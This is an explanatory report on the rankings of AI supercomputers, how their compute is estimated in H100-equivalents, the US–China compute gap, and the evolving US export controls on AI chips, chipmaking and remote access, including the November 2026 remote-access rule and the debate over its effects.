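# Why no Chinese system ranks among the leading AI supercomputers, and what access to computing power means for the US-China AI race

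## What the rankings of AI supercomputers show

An AI supercomputer is a large set of AI chips, usually at a single site, networked closely enough to work on one job. Companies use these machines for training, which builds an AI model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Both require computing power, or compute. An AI data center is the site, including its buildings, power supply and cooling, and can house one or more AI supercomputers.

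The United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in AI, but the largest US data centers are much bigger than the largest Chinese ones. In late November 2026, the five AI data centers with the most known compute were all in the United States, and the largest had about twelve times the compute of the largest Chinese site in the same public database. The US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Analysts disagree about how much of the gap comes from those restrictions and how much comes from the limits of China's own chip factories or from Chinese government decisions. They also disagree about whether the gap will determine which country builds the better AI.

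### From laboratories to companies

For decades, researchers used supercomputers mainly for scientific simulations, such as those of weather, molecules or nuclear explosions. These simulations usually need numbers 64 binary digits (bits) long, because small rounding errors add up over a long calculation. AI training works with much less precise numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) describes a shift between 2019 and 2025 from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and, in part, 8-bit ones. Chips perform many more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a machine can be very fast at AI but unremarkable at physics simulations. This is one reason the Top500, the long-running list of the fastest scientific computers, is a poor guide to AI computing power. Another is that the list relies on voluntary submissions.

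Pilz and colleagues count a system as an AI supercomputer if it contains chips suited to AI training and, when it first came into operation, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. This threshold rises as the leading system improves. At the end of 2026, it is equivalent to almost 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have been an enormous machine a few years earlier.

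In January 2019 the system with the highest power capacity was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which had 27,648 Nvidia chips and drew 13 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. In June 2022 the most expensive system was still a scientific one at Oak Ridge, Frontier, at a reported $200 million. By March 2025 the leading system was Colossus in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI with 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware. It had more than 50 times Summit's performance. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% to 80% over the same six years. A country's rank therefore depends mostly on what companies have been able to buy, power and assemble, and less on its national laboratories than it would have in 2019.

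### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip is sold as a package of several parts. The logic die is the piece of silicon whose transistors do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains, feed data to the computing cores. A further manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the die and the memory. Epoch AI's *FAQ* estimates that dies, packaging, memory and assembly cost four large chip designers roughly $53 billion in 2025, not counting any spending on data centers.

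Memory bandwidth is the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its cores. It matters because cores sit idle while they wait for data, and it matters most when a model handles very long inputs or outputs. Nvidia's B200 has almost double the memory bandwidth of the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

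A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are named in nanometers, and a smaller number generally means denser transistors, which allow more computation per unit of area and per watt. Very few factories can make chips at the advanced nodes. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies for Nvidia and most of its American competitors, and SMIC in Shanghai is the leading Chinese manufacturer. Huawei has used dies from both, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. To make its own AI chips, a country needs dies, memory and packaging, and a shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips.

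### Counting compute

Speed is a count of arithmetic operations per second. For numbers with fractional parts the usual abbreviation is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Since different chips do different amounts of work, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), which count any chip by its speed relative to one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. The conversion in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is a single division. Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains the most detailed public databases on AI hardware, adds up the peak 8-bit speed of all the chips at a site and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. (Nvidia advertises twice that figure, but the higher speed applies only to calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, so Epoch halves it.)

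Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis machine, makes a good worked example because its owner disclosed chip counts in a stock-market filing. The first cluster there had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, each with a peak speed of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

110,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) = 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second

(5.5 × 10²⁰) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 278,000 H100e

A second cluster added 110,000 processors of a slightly newer type, and a further expansion added at least 220,000 more. These additions brought the total to about 440,000 chips by June 2026, equivalent to 1,112,000 H100s (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Each chip there counts as about two and a half H100s, so raw chip counts from different sites or years are not comparable.

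The other common measure is IT power, the electrical power a site can deliver to its computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. For Colossus 2, the filing listed roughly 210, 220 and 400 MW for the servers in the three stages. Epoch AI multiplies the sum by 1.14 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, which gives 946 MW. Cooling and other overhead typically add 20 to 50%. Average consumption is 60 to 80% of these capacities.

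Most owners don't publish chip counts, so Epoch AI usually has to estimate a site's computing power from its electrical power. Its analysts count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimate how much heat they can remove, and infer the IT power from that. They then assume a likely type of chip, based on what is known about the owner's purchases, and convert the power into H100e. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the method first gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is impossible for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. Epoch AI believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

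Ranking data centers by megawatts alone would make China look much closer to the lead than it is. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, has 169 MW of IT power but only an estimated 32,000 H100e. The estimate is low because Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* assumes that the site runs on the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. Lake Mariner, a site that the American AI company Anthropic uses, has about a quarter more power (210 MW) but about nine times the compute (293,000 H100e), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

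The H100e measures arithmetic but leaves out memory bandwidth and the links between chips. That is tolerable for training but can be misleading for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses a new index that includes memory and communication, and reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times over one recent year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times.

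### The largest sites

In late November 2026, Epoch AI had estimates for 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. The table lists the five largest by compute and, for comparison, the largest Chinese site among the 99. The last column divides compute by power.

| Site | Chip owner | Location | Compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Tennessee, US | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
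| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Texas, US | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Indiana, US | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Ohio, US | 770,000 | 676 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Georgia, US | 769,000 | 636 | 1,210 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | ByteDance (speculative) | Inner Mongolia, China | 123,000 | 221 | 560 |

SpaceXAI is the company formerly called xAI. Owners often build supercomputers for other companies. For example, OpenAI uses Oracle's chips at Abilene, and Anthropic uses Amazon's at New Carlisle.

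The order within the top five is not settled. As recently as November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first by power, and Colossus 2 overtook it only with its latest expansion. New Carlisle ranks third by compute because Amazon fills it with chips of its own design, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest. An error of a factor of 1.4 in the estimates would be enough to change the order below first place.

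The same error would not bring a Chinese site near the top. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus that the Chinese operator VNET built for work on large language models, possibly for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The campus probably uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At 123,000 H100e, it has 8% of the compute of Colossus 2. If the estimate for Colossus 2 were 1.4 times too high and the one for Ulanqab 1.4 times too low, Colossus 2 would still have about six times as much compute. This calculation leaves out uncertainty about chip types. On November 6, Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, mostly because it changed its view of which chips the site used. Its power estimate hardly changed. Even so, a site with 221 MW would need several times as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2 to match any of the five leaders.

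Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* implies that Huawei's Horinger data center, at 81,000 H100e, has about 5.5% of the computing power of Colossus 2, based on the newest figure for Colossus 2. The 7% figure also in circulation compares Horinger with Colossus 2 before its latest expansion.

Several Chinese AI supercomputers are in Epoch AI's public database, but no known Chinese site is near the top. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79%, so it could be missing a large site. Countries other than the United States can also host leading sites. Shortly before the late November update, Epoch AI ranked a Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya, fifth by power with 473 MW, more than twice the capacity of Ulanqab.

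The ranking also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch generally groups buildings that lie within about 10 kilometers of each other and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis groups sites more broadly and ranks two of Google's multi-campus clusters first, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, Ohio. Google has no site in Epoch's top five, so the broader definition changes the order among American companies.

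### How fast the record grows

Rankings of AI supercomputers go out of date within months. Epoch AI dates the current race from August 2024, and found in June 2026 that the compute of the record-holding site had doubled every seven months since the race began. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 the following February. New Carlisle took the lead with 300,000 in June 2025. Over the next eleven months, Microsoft's Atlanta site, New Carlisle and Meta's Prometheus all set new records, raising the record to about 760,000. Colossus 2 then passed one million, and its current 1,475,000 fits the seven-month doubling trend almost exactly.

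Power at the largest site has grown more slowly than compute, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Compute there has multiplied by about 3.3 a year and power by about 2.3, so compute per watt has risen by roughly 40% a year, mostly because of better chips. Pilz and colleagues found something similar in the 2019–2025 data. Efficiency improved by 34% a year, almost entirely because owners adopted more efficient chips. They also found that the performance of the leading systems rose 2.5-fold each year, in equal parts from more chips and from faster ones. An owner without access to the faster chips gets only half of that growth and needs more power and buildings to make up the rest.

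The growth rate can also be used to express the Chinese gap in years. A factor of twelve is about three and a half doublings, which take a little over two years at seven months each. This fits the dates, since a site with 123,000 H100e would have been the largest in the world in the autumn and winter of 2024–25. "Twelve times smaller" and "two years behind" therefore describe the same gap, though the choice between them can make it sound larger or smaller. The figure in years also assumes that Chinese builders can follow the American path at the American speed, which is disputed.

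Construction plans suggest that the ratio may narrow for a while. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,824,000 H100e in early 2027, and no other site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of that year. It projects 388,000 for Ulanqab in the third quarter of 2027, about a fifth of Colossus 2. Larger American sites, including Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should follow soon after. These projections can easily slip. In June Epoch expected New Carlisle to pass 800,000 H100e within days, but it did not record this until October. It has since cut by more than a third the planned size of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which is also expected to become the largest.

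### One site and a whole country

The largest site and the national total answer different questions, and the gap between the two countries is not the same in each.

In March 2025, Pilz and colleagues reported that the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They considered the distribution broadly representative, but Federal Reserve staff (2026), working from Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates that instead used customs records and data on domestic chip production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of all the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

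The 15% figure is China's share of known supercomputers, while the 10% figure is its share of all chips, including those in installations too small for any list of supercomputers. The difference between them therefore should not be read as a decline. The newer 10% figure has the better denominator because it does not depend on finding the buildings that house the chips.

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China in total, and its largest known site has twelve times as much as China's. These ratios can differ because even the largest sites hold a small share of the world's compute. In November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), 13 large American sites together had about 2.5 million H100e, or 15% of some 15 million delivered worldwide. Colossus 2 alone would be a tenth of that total, which has since grown. Individual companies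 also spread their compute across sites. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, when no single site had reached half a million.

A country can therefore have a good deal of compute without having a leading site. This matters little for inference, because requests from different users can go to different buildings. Training is harder to divide because the chips must keep exchanging results, which they do fastest when they are close together, so a large single site makes it easier to train a more capable model. This advantage may be shrinking, however. Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus are part of a wider industry effort to train across several campuses, and Pilz and colleagues expected power shortages to lead other companies to do the same. If that works well, the ranking of single sites will become less important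 relative to a country's total compute.

Neither figure shows who uses the machines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of that site's chips, but Anthropic has had use of all its capacity since May 2026. Companies can also rent chips in another country over a network without importing any. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users can reach about an eighth of the world's compute, or some 2.5 million H100e, including rented capacity abroad and smuggled chips. The Ulanqab campus would be only a twentieth of that. Most of the compute available to Chinese companies must be in smaller or unlisted sites at home, or in data centers abroad that a ranking by location counts under another country.

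## The American restrictions on chips, chipmaking and rented computing

American rules now cover four ways for a Chinese company to obtain computing power: buying finished AI chips, making chips at home with foreign memory and machines, ordering chips from a foreign factory, and renting chips in another country. Renting needed no license until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the rules, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations.

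BIS usually restricts a sale by requiring a license rather than banning it outright. The requirement can depend on the product, the country, the buyer or the planned use. Huawei, for example, has been on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted buyers, since 2019. BIS also sets a policy for judging license applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost all of them, while under "case-by-case review" the decision depends on the buyer and the use. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of restricted goods.

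Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. BIS regulates them through its foreign direct product rules, which apply American export controls to a foreign-made product if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as almost every advanced chip factory does.

### The speed limit for finished chips

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

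TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The score includes bit length because otherwise a chip would score higher just for working on shorter numbers. Many chips can work at several bit lengths, and their highest score is the one used. According to the official note reprinted in Gomsa (2026), the score counts only dense arithmetic (without the shortcut for zeros), as is also the case for Epoch AI's H100-equivalents.

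The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. For the H100 and for the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, the calculation at 8 bits is:

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold, and the H20's is about half of it. BIS also uses a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimeters. Without it, a company could replace one large chip with several small ones that each stay below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the main control if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower band with lighter rules covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

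The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100, with many of its arithmetic units disabled, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9. Nvidia thus kept the chip just below both thresholds, 2,400 for performance and 3.2 for density, making it about as fast as a chip of that size could be without entering even the lower band.

These limits date from October 2023 and replaced a weaker test. Under the first rule, issued in October 2022, a chip needed a license only if it was above the speed limit and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did AI calculations as fast as the restricted chips, and Chinese companies could legally buy them for about a year. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance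 density, which brought both chips under the controls.

Another part of the 2023 rule mattered more for data centers abroad. BIS began to require licenses worldwide for controlled chips going to any company headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the rules by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. Some exporters later doubted that this requirement still applied, and BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 confirming that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

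TPP does not measure memory. The table compares four Nvidia chips. The H20 has a seventh of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, which makes it much more useful for inference than its TPP would suggest.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 3.35 |
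| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| GB200 (per processor) | 5,000 | 40,000 | 8.3 | 8.0 |

### Memory, machines and foundries

Limits on finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equally good ones, so BIS also restricts what those factories need. Since October 2022 it has required licenses for chipmaking equipment going to Chinese plants that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or advanced memory. It also bars Americans from supporting such plants without a license. The Netherlands and Japan, where several of the most important toolmakers are based, adopted their own restrictions in 2023. The American rule depended heavily on what the plant made, so a plant making older chips could still buy many of the same tools.

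In December 2024 BIS tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods, with the stated aim of impairing certain countries' ability to make advanced chips. This jurisdiction was essential for controlling HBM because two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. The control covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which included every type in production at the time. On the same day BIS added 140 names to the Entity List, mostly Chinese companies in the chip industry. The rules took effect on December 2, but exporters had until December 31 to comply with some of the Entity List changes, according to Holland & Knight (2024).

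The HBM control applies to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer packages the memory with a processor, the rules for the finished chip apply instead. Nvidia could therefore keep selling H20s, which contain HBM, after Huawei lost the right to buy the same kind of memory for its Ascend chips.

Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, posed a different problem because they may not know who will end up with the chips. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made dies for Huawei's AI chips on another company's orders. BIS responded in January 2025 by shifting the burden of proof. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, when a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data-center chip. That would cover a great many phone and laptop processors, so there are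 ways to overcome the presumption. For example, the chip's designer can be a company that BIS has approved or that qualifies as authorized under the rule's criteria, or the foundry or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Companies have to apply for a place on the approved lists, as BIS (2026) restated in an April notice.

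### The reversals of 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its last major chip rule, which was also its broadest. The "AI diffusion rule" required a license to export advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions for about 18 close allies. Most other countries could each receive up to 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) through 2027 under the general allocation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that the rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Most of the requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce them and would write a replacement.

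Countries such as Malaysia, which had needed no license before 2025, therefore never faced the caps. A company there could freely import Nvidia's best chips and rent them to Chinese customers, unless it was Chinese-owned or on a restricted list. The replacement took 18 months to arrive.

Policy on direct sales to China changed three times in 2025. In April, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. This was an attempt to deal with the weakness of TPP, but the government made the change in a letter to the company and left the general formula alone. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has almost seven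 times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

BIS put the H200 decision into regulation in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and H100 meet both conditions, while the GB200 meets neither. The rule was the first to include memory bandwidth in the general test for finished chips.

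The licenses come with conditions. Pillsbury explains that a seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, or a sample from each batch, before export. Buyers must screen their own customers, and applicants must give BIS a list of remote users headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. American approval has not guaranteed deliveries, because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200.

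### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could legally rent thousands of them from a Malaysian data center. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap in the controls to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. The position was reasonable when cloud computing mostly meant storage and office software.

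BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it filed for public inspection on November 16. It is an interim final rule, so it has legal force while the agency collects comments and considers changes. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, as a recent executive order requires.) BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

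Its central provision, section 744.24, applies to chips according to their planned use. A company needs a license to export an advanced chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows the chip will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a Chinese company. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, or in Macau. The provision also covers the other countries under an American arms embargo. It applies to data centers in any location, including Norway and Malaysia.

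Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP. In chips, this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 GB200 processors

This limit is low by industry standards. The largest American site has almost 2,000 times as much compute, and a machine would need about 20 times as much to meet Pilz and colleagues' definition of an AI supercomputer. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough chips within the limit for experiments or a modest service, but not enough to train a leading model.

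The rule includes several measures against evasion. The threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unit, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a large rental among several of them. An operator that imported chips for European customers and later wants to give them to a Chinese customer needs a license to do so, even if it took no part in the original export. A foreign server maker also cannot rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

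One broad exception covers "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users of social media and online stores. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. It reviews applications for other uses case by case, as it does for H200 sales, which is a milder policy than a presumption of denial.

### Five more countries and a stricter foundry rule

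The second main provision requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user may be, because BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries too high. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also warned that it may impose import restrictions or tighter export rules on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

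Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this license requirement if the exporter files certain reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without that license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips, even if all its customers are Malaysian. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so the remote-access provision would still apply if Microsoft planned to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP at that site to a Chinese company.

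The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. This restores the older license requirements for several dozen countries that the United States considers security risks, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The five new countries were never among those countries, so BIS had to add them separately.

BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip. A less-noticed change for foundries leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a license for such chips. The new limits apply to designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorized, and they also depend on where a designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. They are meant to stop companies from designing an AI chip in one country and having it made in another without American oversight. For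 example, a design firm in Singapore, one of the five added countries, may now find it harder to order advanced chips from TSMC.

### When the rule applies

The whole rule, including the remote-access provision, took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19, 2026. Data centers that were providing significant compute to Chinese companies before that date have a 90-day grace period. Early news reports disagreed about the starting date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), for instance, wrongly reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days.

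| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect, and new exports and transfers need licenses |
| December 21, 2026 | The grace period ends for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | The grace period ends for data centers with existing Chinese customers |

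AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) attributes the two grace-period dates to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and the dates are consistent with the rule. Ninety days from November 19 is February 17. Thirty days is Saturday, December 19, so the deadline for shipments moves to Monday, December 21. So in early December 2026, a company needs a license to send new chips to a data center with a large Chinese customer, but the data center can keep serving that customer with the chips it already has.

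### What the rule leaves open

The treatment of existing rentals is the legally weakest part of the rule. BIS has authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, and it had previously said in its own opinions that renting out computing power was none of these. The new rule mostly stays within that limit by regulating the chips rather than the service. But a data center that bought its chips years ago and has served the same Chinese customer since then is not obviously exporting or transferring anything. If it keeps serving that customer after February without a license, BIS threatens it with "future export restrictions", which could cut it off from new chips but is not the same as declaring the service illegal. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, and advises companies to consider raising their concerns during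 the comment period.

Congress could settle the question of authority. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled goods. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that a perceived gap in the agency's powers helped the bill pass. The bill would still need to pass the Senate and be signed before it could support the November rule.

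Data centers inside the United States may be another gap. The license requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. None of these happens when an American operator buys an Nvidia chip and runs it in Texas. On its face, the new provision would not stop that operator from renting the chip remotely to a Chinese company, although other rules on restricted buyers and military uses might.

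The exception for recommender systems will be hard to police. The same chips can rank videos and train language models, and the Chinese companies with the largest recommender systems, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, also build some of China's best AI models. A data center operator would have to know what its customers are running, but cloud customers usually expect their work to be private. It is also unclear how the exception fits with the 90-day deadline for existing services.

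The threshold has a similar weakness. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, which would be a poor way to train one large model but might work well for inference. Whether BIS would treat this as evasion depends on how it interprets "linked" and on how much operators can learn about one another's customers.

The largest uncertainty is how BIS will use its discretion. Under case-by-case review, it could approve most rentals or almost none, and the administration's January rule on H200s already allows powerful chips to be licensed for China itself. If BIS approved many H200 sales but few rentals, a Chinese company might find it easier to get permission to own chips in Shanghai than to rent them in Johor.

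In September 2025 BIS also extended its controls to affiliates of companies on the Entity List and certain other lists, so that a listed company could not buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Two months later it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027, when the rule is due to return.

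## Three views of the gap and what follows from it

Whether these rules make sense depends on why China has so much less compute and on what it could do with more. Supporters of the restrictions think a lack of chips explains the gap, and that the gap will decide which country leads in AI. One group of critics thinks the restrictions backfire, because they take the Chinese market away from American companies and help Chinese chipmakers grow. Another thinks the size of a country's largest AI supercomputer is a poor measure of how much the country will gain from AI. The positions overlap. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes both criticisms, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has published arguments for more than one side.

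### Chips as the deciding advantage

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire argues in detail for the restrictions. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration wrote most of the rules.

McGuire claims that computing hardware is the one part of AI in which the United States has a clear lead. He thinks China is level or ahead in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. He attributes the hardware gap to the restrictions on foreign foundries and chipmaking equipment. He also points out that the compute needed to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A country whose supply grows more slowly than that falls further behind each year, so the restrictions should become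 more effective over time.

American cloud companies were also investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. McGuire thinks the main reason was that the Chinese companies couldn't get the chips to fill them, rather than that they wanted less compute. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party traces the shortage to China's weakness in chipmaking equipment, which it says leads to weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud computing and less capable models.

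McGuire used these premises to estimate how H200 sales would affect China's computing power. He supposed Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced that year, a modest share for a company that earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the restrictions. To avoid exaggerating the effect, he assumed Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, twice his central forecast. Huawei's best chip had 80% of the H200's TPP, so two million would be worth at most 1.6 million H200s. Adding three million H200s would therefore roughly triple the compute China gained in 2026. McGuire thinks Chinese factories alone could not reach that level until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

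Such sales would also change the ranking of sites. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would get 750,000 in 2026, almost three times as many as the largest data center held when McGuire wrote. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so a company that put all its chips in one place would have about as much compute as Microsoft's Atlanta site, now the fifth largest in the world, but only half as much as Colossus 2.

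Events have so far fallen well short of this scenario. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, so McGuire was about right on demand, but BIS approved only 879,868. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records describe the chips as "Approved, not shipped".

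The January rule made three million unlikely, because it limits a chip's sales to China to half of its American sales. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in total and assumed that 85% had gone to American customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Even the smaller number would matter to individual companies. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent. If these were all H200s and Tencent installed them at one site, that site would have more compute than any known site in China today. McGuire opposed the January rule too, describing it as "strategically incoherent and unenforceable" in the subtitle of *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*.

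In its early 2025 paper on DeepSeek, CSIS argues that Nvidia's sales depended on how many chips TSMC could make, because there were always more buyers than chips. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's Jensen Huang to take more of their money. Any chip sold to China would therefore have meant one fewer for another customer, most likely an American one, so the restrictions both slow China and speed up the United States.

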